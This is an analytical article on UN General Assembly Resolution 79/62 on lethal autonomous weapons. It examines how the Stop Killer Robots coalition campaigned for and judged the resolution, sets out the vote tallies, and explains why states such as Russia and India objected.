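# Stop Killer Robots and UN General Assembly Resolution 79/62 on Autonomous Weapons

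## What Resolution 79/62 decided and how it came about

The United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/62, on lethal autonomous weapons systems, on 2 December 2024. An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, uses sensor data to select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. UN documents often add the word "lethal" and shorten the name to LAWS. The Assembly scheduled two days of open talks in New York for 2025 and urged an existing expert group in Geneva to finish its work, but it did not start negotiations on a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for such a treaty, supported the resolution but called the omission extremely disappointing.

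### The coalition and the treaty it wants

The coalition was formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in April 2013. Several of its early members had worked on the bans on antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers (Human Rights Watch, 2013). Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign until 2021 and still sits on its steering committee. Its reports on the UN talks are among the fullest, but it is a party to the dispute. In 2024 the coalition had more than 250 member organisations in 70 countries. It now has more than 300 in over 75 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*.

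Stop Killer Robots defines autonomous weapons broadly. The definition in its *Our policies* covers systems that, for some period after activation, can apply force without anyone approving the particular strike, so that sensor processing determines the exact object, time and place of the attack. Weapons of this kind already exist. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, a note from the American Society of International Law, lists among its examples the Phalanx, an American system that detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles, and the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches an area for radar emitters and dives on them.

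The coalition's standard for such weapons is "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) says this requires a user who understands well enough how the system works and the conditions where it will be used, and who can limit how long and over what area it operates. The system must also be predictable and reliable. According to the submission, a person can foresee the effects of an attack, judge whether it is lawful and moral, and answer for it afterwards only if these requirements are met.

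This standard leads to a treaty design that diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The coalition would prohibit systems that nobody can use with meaningful human control, for instance because the user cannot limit where they operate. It would also prohibit all systems that target people, even those under meaningful human control, because it believes that sorting human beings by sensor data reduces them to objects. All other systems would remain legal, subject to rules on design, development and use.

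Many governments accept a two-tier approach but not the coalition's version of the first tier. States usually propose banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law, which leaves open whether a weapon that targets soldiers is acceptable.

### Why the matter reached the General Assembly

States first took up autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The treaty consists of a framework and five protocols on particular types of weapon, and a sixth protocol could deal with autonomous ones. The parties held a first informal meeting of experts in 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to the *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

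The CCW decides by consensus, so one party can block a proposal that all the others accept. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) called this the main reason the talks had produced no substantive outcome since 2014. The rule's effect was clearest at the convention's review conference in December 2021, where a few countries blocked progress on autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) describes. The parties kept the consensus rule, although IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, had urged them earlier that year to switch to majority voting. Its *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021) predicted that without this change states would probably pursue a treaty elsewhere.

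There is a serious case for keeping it, because the CCW's 128 parties include all the major military powers, and a treaty without them would leave out the states most likely to build these weapons. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chairs the GGE, argued in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, his briefing to the New York talks of May 2025, that a slow agreement everyone supports is better than a quick one with little support among militarily significant states. The coalition answers that some parties do not want a treaty at all, so talks in that forum will not produce one however long they last.

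In the General Assembly, by contrast, every UN member has a vote, and a majority can pass a resolution over any state's objection. A resolution does not create a treaty, and treaties bind only the states that join them. But the Assembly can open treaty negotiations, as it did in December 2016 for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In its 2024 submission, the coalition called for a negotiating mandate from the Assembly "as soon as possible".

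UN disarmament negotiations have traditionally aimed for consensus, whatever the formal voting rules (UNODA, 2026). Even a sponsor that is sure of its majority may therefore give up some of a resolution's content to keep the support of reluctant states.

### From the first resolution to Austria's draft

On 5 October 2023, António Guterres, who heads the UN as its Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, who leads the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly called on states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Two processes then advanced almost in parallel.

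The CCW parties gave the GGE a new mandate in Geneva in November. The Group was to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument". This wording allows for a treaty, a political declaration or something weaker, and does not require the Group to negotiate any of them. In den Bosch said in New York that a legally binding instrument went beyond the mandate.

In New York on 22 December 2023, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, 78/241, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. Austria had proposed the resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, which has four operative paragraphs and is largely procedural. The Assembly stressed the urgency of the problem, asked the Secretary-General to report on the views of states and outside organisations, and put the item on the next year's agenda. The resolution does not use the word "treaty" or any equivalent.

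UN Secretary-General Guterres published the report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), in the summer of 2024 as document A/79/88. It drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and 33 from the Red Cross and civil society, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Most of the report summarizes what governments wrote, and they disagreed on basic points. They had no agreed definition. Some wanted to exclude anti-aircraft and missile defences that have operated for decades. Some thought "lethal" did not belong in the term, since lethality depends on how a weapon is used. Several asked for negotiations on a binding instrument, while several others held that existing humanitarian law was enough.

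Stop Killer Robots reviewed the same 58 submissions and found that 35 clearly supported negotiating a binding instrument, while 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation. Only 12 mentioned a need to prohibit systems that target people, which shows that the coalition's own first tier was far from widely shared. These figures cover only the governments that chose to make submissions, some of them jointly, so they do not measure opinion across the UN membership.

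In his own conclusions to the report, Guterres called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and said international law should ban them. He repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit systems that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. His practical suggestion to the Assembly was much milder. He wrote that states "could consider holding informal consultations" on the matters in the report, and Resolution 79/62 followed that suggestion.

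Austria submitted the draft, numbered L.77, on 17 October 2024 to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes on drafts before the full Assembly does. According to the committee's report, the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (2024), the draft had 27 co-sponsors besides Austria, 15 that submitted it with Austria and 12 that joined later. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) gives 26 because its list omits Paraguay. Austria told the committee that the draft built on the 2023 text and responded to the Secretary-General's recommendations, as reported in UN Press' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*.

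### What the text does

A UN resolution opens with a preamble, which gives background, followed by numbered operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly acts. The UN General Assembly's Resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), has twelve operative paragraphs. Only three begin with "decides", two about the New York talks and one about the next agenda. In the other nine, the Assembly notes, welcomes, encourages, invites or requests.

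Paragraphs 3 to 5 support the Geneva process. The Assembly stressed the importance of dealing with autonomous weapons within the purposes of the CCW. It encouraged all UN members to take part in the GGE, and asked those that had not joined the CCW to attend as observers and consider joining the convention. It called on the GGE to fulfil its 2023 mandate "as soon as possible, preferably by the end of 2025", and invited the CCW parties to take the Secretary-General's report into account.

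The date added little new pressure. In den Bosch described the same preference as part of the Group's existing instructions, under which the report was due only at the CCW's review conference at the end of 2026. The Group missed the preferred date and held its final session in 2026, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) recounts.

Paragraphs 7 to 11 contain the one new thing, "open informal consultations" in New York, and set their terms:

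- The meeting would last two days, in 2025, with the Secretary-General providing support.
- Its subject would be the Secretary-General's report, including proposals that the GGE had not discussed in detail.
- All member and observer states could participate fully, as could international and regional organisations, the Red Cross and civil society, including scientists and industry.
- It would take place "in full complementarity" with the GGE and in a way that supported the Group's mandate, if possible after one of the Group's meetings. The Group's chair would receive an invitation to brief the participants.

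These terms let states outside the CCW speak on an equal footing and discuss issues that the Geneva talks had largely left aside. Human Rights Watch listed ethics, human rights law, proliferation and regional stability among these issues, and in den Bosch himself attributed such gaps to his Group's narrow mandate and limited meeting days.

The terms also kept the meeting from rivalling the GGE. Its stated purpose was to further the international community's "understanding of the issues involved", and the resolution does not provide for an outcome document, a recommendation or a second round. Klare (2024) reports in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official in charge of disarmament and a central figure in the drafting, regretted the two-day limit and the loss of a more explicit focus on regulation. He still welcomed the new venue as a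 way to raise the issue's political profile.

Paragraph 12 put "Lethal autonomous weapons systems" on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, in 2025. This routine step gave sponsors an opportunity to propose another resolution.

The resolution mentions a treaty only in its preamble, where the Assembly wrote that it was "noting" the Secretary-General's repeated calls to urgently conclude negotiations on a legally binding instrument, in line with a two-tier approach. In UN drafting, "noting" acknowledges something without committing anyone to it. The clause omits Guterres's 2026 deadline. In the same preamble, the Assembly was more positive about the GGE, "welcoming" its "ongoing and valuable work". The preamble also stresses "the role of humans in the use of force" but does not mention meaningful human control, the coalition's central phrase.

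Even the noting clause went further than the 2023 resolution, which had not mentioned a treaty. The new preamble also reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. But no operative paragraph opened treaty negotiations, set a date for them or requested preparations. Human Rights Watch attributed this to vigorous opposition from a few states, notably the United States.

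### The votes

The First Committee adopted the draft on 5 November 2024, and the full Assembly adopted it on 2 December. The table below gives the vote totals for this resolution and the first one, in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Resolution | First Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |

The 166 votes for Resolution 79/62 were a record, as Human Rights Watch said, but its claim that they showed growing support is doubtful. Seventeen more states voted in the Assembly in 2024 than in 2023, and the share in favour stayed at about nine in ten. In the committee, where 177 states voted in both years, the yes votes fell by three.

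States could vote for the resolution without supporting a treaty, because the text did not propose negotiating one. In its mid-2024 submission, Stop Killer Robots counted just over 115 states in favour of a legally binding instrument, about fifty fewer than voted for the resolution that December.

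## How the coalition judged the resolution

### The campaign for a yes vote

In 2023 and 2024, Stop Killer Robots asked governments to vote for a resolution that fell short of what it wanted. Its slogan both times was #VoteAgainstTheMachine, which meant voting yes to oppose autonomous weapons. The coalition launched the slogan in the autumn of 2023, shortly before the General Assembly's first vote on the subject. Its *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems Gives States Historic Opportunity* (2023) presented a yes vote as a step towards negotiations.

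In its question-and-answer leaflet *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023), Stop Killer Robots acknowledged that the first resolution did not explicitly call for negotiations and that states would have to decide later how and when to proceed. The coalition supported a yes vote mainly because every UN member could use the General Assembly to raise subjects that the Geneva talks had largely passed over. According to its *5 Reasons why a resolution at the UNGA is vital for progress* (2023), these included "digital dehumanisation", the coalition's term for reducing people to data.

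In 2024 campaigners used the slogan at street events in cities including Buenos Aires, Soweto, New York, London and Tokyo. According to SGI (2024), a Buddhist organisation that took part, they carried a petition and a human-shaped cardboard figure covered in data. Stop Killer Robots' campaign page, *Vote Against The Machine*, also supplied a template letter asking members of parliament to sign a pledge. The petition, run with Amnesty International, called on governments to launch treaty negotiations, which neither resolution did.

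By the time of Austria's draft resolution, the coalition wanted the General Assembly itself to start negotiations. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had met in Geneva in the last week of August 2024 and spent nearly three of its five days on how to characterise an autonomous weapon. On the final day delegates received a new version of the characterisation, which the chair had worked out in private with a small group of states. After that session Stop Killer Robots (2024) wrote that it had urged states to adopt a resolution in October "mandating negotiations". Austria's draft instead offered two days of informal talks.

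In its October statement to the First Committee, Stop Killer Robots called the draft "a positive step forward" and urged all states to vote for it. It said the talks would make room for ethical concerns, human rights law, international criminal law and uses of autonomous weapons outside armed conflict. It also said that states should not delay a treaty any longer, but it did not criticise the draft for leaving out negotiations. The coalition was asking for votes and had little reason to dwell on the draft's weaknesses, so the statement is weak evidence of what it thought of the draft.

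### The verdict of November 2024

The coalition gave its full judgement in a statement after the First Committee adopted the draft on 5 November. People usually quote phrases from this statement as the coalition's reaction to Resolution 79/62, although the Assembly did not adopt the resolution until four weeks later.

Stop Killer Robots praised the talks more than anything else in the resolution. For the first time, all states, including those outside the CCW, would discuss autonomous weapons at the UN in New York, and they could take up ethics and human rights. The coalition wanted states to use the meeting to build "strong foundations for treaty negotiations". It also had its own stake in open participation. At the August session in Geneva, Russia had argued that the rules of procedure barred non-governmental organisations from speaking in official plenary meetings, but the resolution promised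 civil society full participation in New York.

The coalition said autonomous weapons needed a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". The New York talks met both conditions, but they met the second mainly because they had no decisions for anyone to block.

The coalition criticised the resolution for lacking a negotiating mandate. It called the text "a small step forward" but found it "extremely disappointing" that it did not reflect the majority's "clear desire" to launch negotiations urgently. It said states had missed an opportunity to respond to current conflicts. It blamed a small number of highly militarised states for demanding cuts, and did not fault Austria and the other main sponsors, who in its view had taken pains to make the text support the GGE's existing work.

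The coalition had reason to support the resolution even though it was extremely disappointed by it. By voting day, the most it could gain was a new forum, and a defeat would have left it with only the one in Geneva. It expressed its disappointment so strongly in good part because of what it had asked for in August.

The coalition gave two reasons why the delay mattered. First, it said reports of Israel's use of military AI in Gaza had shown the harm that comes from using automation to speed up violence. Second, it said countries were already competing for military advantage through autonomy, and it pointed to the weapons programmes of the United States and Russia without naming any particular system.

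The Gaza argument needs care because most of the reports were not about autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' August briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), links its remark on Gaza to a +972 Magazine investigation into Lavender, a system the Israeli army reportedly used to mark people as suspected militants. Human officers still approved the strikes, so Lavender falls outside the coalition's own definition of an autonomous weapon. The coalition seems to have been aware of this problem, since it had referred to Israel's "military AI tools" in October and to "wider military AI tools" in November. Klare's news report did not keep the distinction, and said the coalition's comments also followed Israel's reported use of "autonomous weapons systems".

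The coalition therefore used Gaza as an analogy. It argues that the tools used there and autonomous weapons both cause harm through the pursuit of speed, the treatment of people as objects, and automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Stop Killer Robots set out this view at more length in a later submission to the UN on military AI. If a person who formally approves each strike can end up doing so without real scrutiny, removing that person looks worse. This is a reasonable argument for wanting rules soon, but it does not show that the treaty the coalition was asking for would have prevented the harm in Gaza, since a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not have covered the tools used there. The coalition previously focused "solely on autonomous weapons systems" but has since widened its work to AI-enabled targeting and decision-support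 systems, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*.

About a week after the committee vote, the coalition took a milder tone when it addressed the CCW parties at their annual meeting of 13 to 15 November. Stop Killer Robots (2024) described the resolution as "a welcome response" to the joint call by Guterres and Spoljaric for a treaty by 2026, but regretted that a few states had drastically lowered the text's ambition. It reminded the parties that the resolution urged them to finish their work, preferably by the end of 2025, and told them that the coalition's members were "watching for an outcome".

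### A cooler response than in 2023

The coalition had greeted the 2023 resolution more warmly, even though it did less. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), published after the committee vote of 1 November, described the resolution as "lighting a path towards a legal framework" and a "much needed infusion of energy and purpose". The coalition made the same complaint it would make a year later, that the text did not go far enough to call for negotiations, but gave it only half a sentence, followed by praise.

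In 2024 the coalition devoted much of its statement to the complaint and now described the resolution as a small step forward. It was more positive only about the forum, because there was now a meeting to prepare for. Higher expectations explain most of the change. The first resolution was an achievement simply because it was the first, and the coalition had told its supporters in advance not to expect a mandate. The second came after the Secretary-General's report and a large international conference in Vienna, and Guterres's 2026 deadline was a year closer.

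The coalition had been similarly disappointed in September 2024, when world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad UN agreement on international cooperation. It welcomed the Pact's reference to autonomous weapons but regretted that the final wording was much weaker than earlier drafts. Stop Killer Robots' *Pact for the Future directs states to advance discussions on killer robots* (2024) argued that the text did not reflect the majority's view that a treaty was urgently needed. The coalition repeated the complaint in almost the same words in November 2025, when it called the third resolution "extremely disappointing", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

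The coalition's headline for the 2024 vote described "resounding support", but its statement that year did not mention the fall in co-sponsors, a sign that support had weakened. On the coalition's own lists, 42 states besides Austria co-sponsored the first resolution in 2023, and only 26 co-sponsored the second. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were among those that dropped out. Fiji, a co-sponsor in 2023, abstained when the Assembly voted in December 2024.

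### Did a majority want negotiations?

The coalition's disappointment depends on the claim that most states wanted to launch negotiations on a binding instrument. In October and November 2024, the coalition put the number at more than 120, above the 97 needed for a majority of the UN's 193 members.

The figure comes from Automated Decision Research, which Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring* describes as the coalition's monitoring and research team. It had risen quickly in the coalition's campaign material, from "over 90" and then 100 in the autumn of 2023 to just over 115 by mid-2024. *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide to national positions, shows 129 countries in favour of a binding instrument, 12 against and 54 undecided as of the following spring. An advocacy group's tally deserves some suspicion, but this one lists its reading of each state's position, so others can check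 it. In late 2024, about two dozen entries would have had to be wrong to eliminate the majority.

The coalition was less clear about what the 120 states supported. In mid-2024 it wrote of states that favoured a legally binding instrument. By October it said the 120 had "called to launch negotiations", which is a stronger claim. In neither case did it say where the negotiations should take place. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries endorsed a communiqué in Costa Rica in February 2023 that called for "the urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument. Other supporters were more specific about how the instrument should be negotiated.

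Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) shows that governments supporting a treaty differed on where to negotiate it. Costa Rica wanted an open mandate within the UN to begin negotiations, and Brazil wanted to explore every avenue. Bulgaria and Chile also supported a binding instrument, but as a further protocol to the CCW. Argentina supported one too and considered the CCW the appropriate forum, though it saw some advantages in others. Of the 58 submissions, 27 treated the CCW as the preferable or appropriate place for the discussions. A government that wanted a protocol negotiated in Geneva counts as a treaty supporter but might still have opposed a resolution that started negotiations in New York.

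There is good evidence that a majority of states favoured a treaty in 2024, but much less evidence that a majority would have voted that autumn to start negotiating one through the Assembly. The Assembly never voted on that question. If the sponsors had been sure of 120 votes for a mandate, they could have passed one over the objections of the United States and Russia. They may have lacked the votes, or they may have preferred a weaker text with more support.

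The 161 votes in committee and 166 in the Assembly do not show how many states supported negotiating a treaty. Australia voted for the resolution on 2 December, according to the UN General Assembly's roll call, although it had told the Secretary-General that it did not support negotiating a binding instrument or creating a parallel process for one. The United States also voted yes, although its submission earlier that year had called the GGE the "best opportunity to advance international efforts". Under the coalition's slogan, both countries had voted against the machine, but the statement announcing the result cited American weapons development as a reason for alarm.

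The closest thing to a test of support for a treaty is a separate vote on the preambular clause that notes the Secretary-General's calls for one. The Assembly kept the clause by 138 votes to 1, with 20 abstentions, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), a record kept by the disarmament monitoring project Reaching Critical Will. The clause received 28 fewer yes votes than the whole resolution, partly because fewer states took part in the votes on single paragraphs, but the abstentions suggest that some governments were uneasy even with a mention of a treaty.

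Far more states have also supported a binding instrument in principle than have said they are ready to negotiate on a particular text. In August 2026 the coalition counted 130 states in favour of an instrument and just over 70 that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft.

### After the Assembly vote

The coalition seems not to have published a separate assessment of the Assembly's 2 December vote. Its undated post written after the November meeting of the CCW parties still cites the 161 votes in committee. SGI's 9 December report on the Assembly vote quoted the coalition's line about a forum "blockable by none", from the November statement.

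Its member organisations did respond. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the coalition, issued a statement in its own name on 5 December 2024 that is often mistaken for the campaign's reaction. It was more upbeat than the coalition had been a month earlier. Mary Wareham, the organisation's deputy director for crisis, conflict and arms, saw a "strong appetite for tackling fundamental concerns" in the result and said the challenge now was to move from talking to negotiating. Human Rights Watch described the two days of consultations as "a new forum under UN auspices" and urged governments to attend "with the goal of adopting a legally binding treaty". This was unrealistic as a forecast, because the consultations could not adopt anything, but Human Rights Watch was lobbying the governments that would attend.

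*Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*, a post published the same month by the British disarmament group Article 36, gave a similar assessment. The group regretted the two-day limit on the consultations but saw them as a chance to build momentum towards legal rules.

In its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called 2024 "a pivotal moment" and listed the final tally of 166 states "voting against the machine" among the signs of growing momentum towards a treaty.

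## What the coalition said of the states that opposed, abstained or weakened the text

### The roll call

Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against Resolution 79/62 on 2 December 2024. According to the UN General Assembly's roll call, 15 states abstained. Six of them are in eastern Europe: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. The others were China, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye. Nine others, including Azerbaijan and Venezuela, did not vote.

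The list had changed since December 2023, when Belarus, India, Mali and Russia cast the four votes against the first resolution (Human Rights Watch, 2024). A year later, India abstained and Mali voted in favour, while North Korea, which had abstained in 2023, voted against. Madagascar, Niger and the United Arab Emirates moved from abstaining to voting in favour. Nine of the 15 states that abstained had not done so in 2023: India, Fiji, Nicaragua and the six eastern European states.

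Stop Killer Robots did not comment on any of these shifts. Its November statement gave the committee's totals and named the co-sponsors, but not the states that voted no or abstained. Human Rights Watch listed both groups in full in December and added that many of these states had been investing heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons. That is a fair description of Russia, China and Israel, but it does little to explain Fiji's vote.

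### Who weakened the text

The coalition criticised "highly-militarised states" that, it said, had demanded changes during negotiations over the draft that significantly reduced the resolution's scope. It did not identify these states. In the same statement, it named Israel, the United States and Russia, but only for their weapons programmes and their use of military AI.

Human Rights Watch singled out the United States for opposing a negotiating mandate. Acheson (2024) wrote in *From the Ashes of the First Committee*, an editorial for the monitoring project Reaching Critical Will, that most of the nuclear-armed states had managed to "significantly water down" the plan for consultations. Acheson also accused France, the United Kingdom and the United States by name of undermining the resolution.

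All three voted for it, so the roll call doesn't show who weakened the text and may even mislead. Sponsors have little reason to make concessions to a state that will vote no whatever they write, and Russia had already voted against the milder resolution of 2023. They have more reason to accommodate a government that might vote yes, so the states with the most influence over the wording were probably among the 166 that voted for the resolution.

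It is harder to say what they removed. The sponsors do not seem to have published any earlier draft. The bargaining was probably over before Austria submitted the text, L.77, in October, since L.77 lacks the "Rev.1" suffix that marks revised drafts in the Reaching Critical Will record of that session.

The remaining evidence comes from people who took part in the talks or followed them closely. Austria's Alexander Kmentt expressed regrets to Klare that suggest Austria had wanted more than two days of discussions and a more explicit focus on regulation. Article 36 reported that the two-day limit followed "a concerted push" by states opposed to holding discussions outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It added that some had hoped for a more formal step towards treaty negotiations.

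These accounts do not show that any draft contained a negotiating mandate. The United States may have had one deleted, or the sponsors may never have written one because they knew the Americans would object. The claim that a few states cut the text back is credible, since an Austrian official and several campaigners gave similar accounts. But the campaigners work closely together, and none quoted any deleted wording.

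Stop Killer Robots said the cuts showed why autonomous weapons needed a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". This does not quite follow, because states obtained the cuts in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and they succeeded because the sponsors wanted broad support. The Assembly's advantage was that opponents could not stop the resolution altogether, as a single objection would have done under the CCW's consensus rule. Acheson made this point about the whole session, saying that the heavily militarised states had failed to prevent any initiative from going forward.

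### Geneva or New York

Russia, which voted no, objected mainly to the choice of forum. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the sponsors' real aim was to open a parallel track in New York "under the pretext of ensuring inclusivity", which would undermine the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva. Russia argued that the GGE already includes the key states working on the technology and balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. It said two days of talks elsewhere would add nothing and could make it harder for the CCW parties to reach consensus.

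The sponsors' answer was in the text, which required the talks to support the GGE's mandate and invited the Group's chair to brief the meeting. When the consultations opened in May 2025, Austria (2025) called them "an important bridge" between the General Assembly and the work in Geneva, and noted that states might later join the CCW or attend its meetings as observers.

Russia had some basis for its suspicion, though. Article 36 wrote that states will have to launch negotiations outside the CCW, either through the Assembly or in a process of their own, if they are to agree on new rules at all. It hoped that the New York talks would build momentum for this. Kmentt wanted the GGE to move to treaty negotiations, but with pressure from other forums, including the Assembly. The resolution did not create a rival to the GGE, but some of its supporters hoped that one would follow. Article 36 presumed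 that the opponents feared this outcome because talks under the Assembly could lead to results "they might dislike but could not veto".

Many states that neither voted no nor abstained were also reluctant to move discussions out of Geneva. Article 36 described governments as ranging "from the cautious to the extremely resistant" about taking any discussions outside the CCW. Some wanted the GGE to use its full mandate, which ran until the 2026 review conference, before they tried anything else, a view that a government could hold while still wanting a treaty.

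Russia's argument that the GGE was already open to everyone was weaker. States outside the CCW can attend, but they need diplomats available to do so. Article 36 pointed out that Caribbean and Pacific states have shown strong interest in regulating autonomous weapons, but many have no representation in Geneva or have not joined the convention.

Russia also cited the GGE's rules of procedure as proof that the group was open, although in August it had relied on such rules to argue that non-governmental organisations could not speak in official plenary meetings. A week after the explanation of vote, Russia blocked the adoption of the rules of procedure at the CCW parties' annual meeting. The parties lost much of the first day as a result, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024). This supported the coalition's argument about forums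 better than the cuts to the resolution did.

### Whether new law is needed

Russia's other objections would apply in any forum. It said international humanitarian law already fully covers autonomous weapons and does not need adapting. It opposed "artificial" prohibitions and deadlines and wanted states to concentrate on carrying out their existing obligations.

Acheson replied by quoting Russia's own statement from a debate on weapons in outer space at the same session. Russia had called it unacceptable to suggest that states would "limit themselves to reaffirming already existing international legal norms". The contrast is awkward for Russia, but it does not show that existing law is inadequate for autonomous weapons.

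The coalition's case for new rules is based on the need for human control. It wants a treaty to require the conditions that let a person foresee an attack's effects and judge whether the attack is lawful. Russia's explanation of vote does not mention human control, so it does not answer this argument.

Russia also objected that the resolution focused on the dangers of autonomous weapons. It argued that these weapons can be much more effective than human operators and can "reduce the likelihood of errors and miscalculations", and that any discussion should weigh these advantages too. The sponsors had already accepted part of this argument in the preamble to Resolution 79/62, where the UN General Assembly recognised that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances".

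The argument about error works better against the coalition for some targets than for others. Article 36 would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people partly because of the risk of bias and discriminatory outcomes. More accurate systems might reduce that risk, but Article 36 also considers such weapons an affront to human dignity, and greater accuracy would not answer that objection. The coalition accepts regulated use of weapons aimed at missiles or vehicles, so the dispute there is mostly about how predictable the systems are and whether the rules should be binding.

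Russia also considered the resolution's emphasis on ethics and human rights unwarranted. It said that principles of humanity, public conscience and human rights law could not by themselves justify banning a type of weapon. It complained too that the text switched between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems", which could complicate the GGE's attempt to agree on a common characterisation. The resolution does use both terms, with the longer one in the title and some paragraphs and the shorter one in others.

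### India's abstention

Like Russia, India preferred Geneva as the forum, but it raised fewer objections. *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2024), from the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, called the CCW the appropriate forum for balancing military necessity against humanitarian concerns. India abstained on the two main paragraphs setting up the New York talks on the grounds that parallel processes duplicate "efforts and resources". India did not say that the sponsors wanted to undermine the GGE.

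India voted against two paragraphs of the preamble. In one, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons, including human rights law and international criminal law. India said those two bodies of law fall outside the First Committee's subject matter. The other lists possible consequences of autonomous weapons, such as an arms race, escalation and proliferation to non-state actors. India thought this paragraph stretched the discussion beyond the GGE's topic and brought in contentious concepts. Each paragraph received one vote against in the committee, which must have been India's, and even Russia only abstained.

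India's objection clashed directly with the position of Stop Killer Robots, which had told the same committee in October that one merit of the New York talks was that states could discuss human rights law and international criminal law there. But India was objecting to which body should handle the subject, and did not deny that human rights law applies to weapons. The preamble partly supports both sides. It notes that the UN Human Rights Council had already passed a resolution on new military technologies in 2022, which suggests that another body already deals with the subject. It also reaffirms the General Assembly's "wide substantive scope".

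India did not explain why it had softened its vote. By its own reasoning, the second resolution was more objectionable, because the first only requested a report, while the second set up a meeting outside the CCW.

### The other abstentions

China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye had abstained in 2023 as well. Reaching Critical Will lists them among the speakers who explained their votes to the committee in 2024, but does not give their reasons. Israel had joined Russia in requesting recorded votes on the draft. Human Rights Watch names Israel, India, Russia and the United States, but not China, among the military powers that have used the consensus rule to block treaty proposals in Geneva.

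None of the six eastern European states that abstained in 2024 appears among the speakers, though some may have joined a statement that the United States made for a group of countries. Article 36 suggested that some states may have abstained because they are close to a war and want to keep every military option open. It attributed other abstentions to a longer-standing resistance to limits on weapons development.

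The explanation is plausible, since Ukraine was fighting a Russian invasion and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all border Russia. But fear of Russia did not determine every government's position in the region. Finland has a much longer border with Russia than any of those four and voted yes, and Norway and Moldova co-sponsored the resolution.

### The votes on single paragraphs

The Assembly also voted separately on 19 of the resolution's 28 paragraphs and kept all of them, as the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* recorded. The only operative paragraphs not put to a separate vote were 3 to 5, which support the Geneva process. Russia told the committee that it had opposed ten paragraphs and abstained on the others put to a vote. In 2023, it had announced votes against only four, according to the United Nations record of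 that year's committee meeting.

The table shows the Assembly's votes on seven of the paragraphs and on the whole resolution. The totals are from Reaching Critical Will and are listed in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Part of the resolution | Vote | States taking part | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for a comprehensive and inclusive approach (paragraph 6) | 152–0–9 | 161 | 94% |
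| Item on the next year's agenda (paragraph 12) | 150–2–8 | 160 | 94% |
| Regional and international conferences (preamble) | 149–5–4 | 158 | 94% |
| International law, including human rights law (preamble) | 145–1–10 | 156 | 93% |
| Secretary-General's calls for a treaty (preamble) | 138–1–20 | 159 | 87% |
| Decision to hold consultations, and their purpose (paragraph 7) | 136–2–20 | 158 | 86% |
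| New York venue, two days, open participation (paragraph 9) | 134–3–21 | 158 | 85% |
| Whole resolution | 166–3–15 | 184 | 90% |

Paragraph 9, which fixed the New York venue, received 32 fewer yes votes than the resolution as a whole, mostly because fewer states voted on it. The whole resolution drew 184 states and paragraph 9 drew 158, which leaves a net difference of six, matching the rise in abstentions. The clause on the Secretary-General's treaty calls received 28 fewer yes votes than the whole, and 25 fewer states took part. Turnout was low on every paragraph, including those that hardly anyone opposed, so most of the missing states were probably not staying away in protest.

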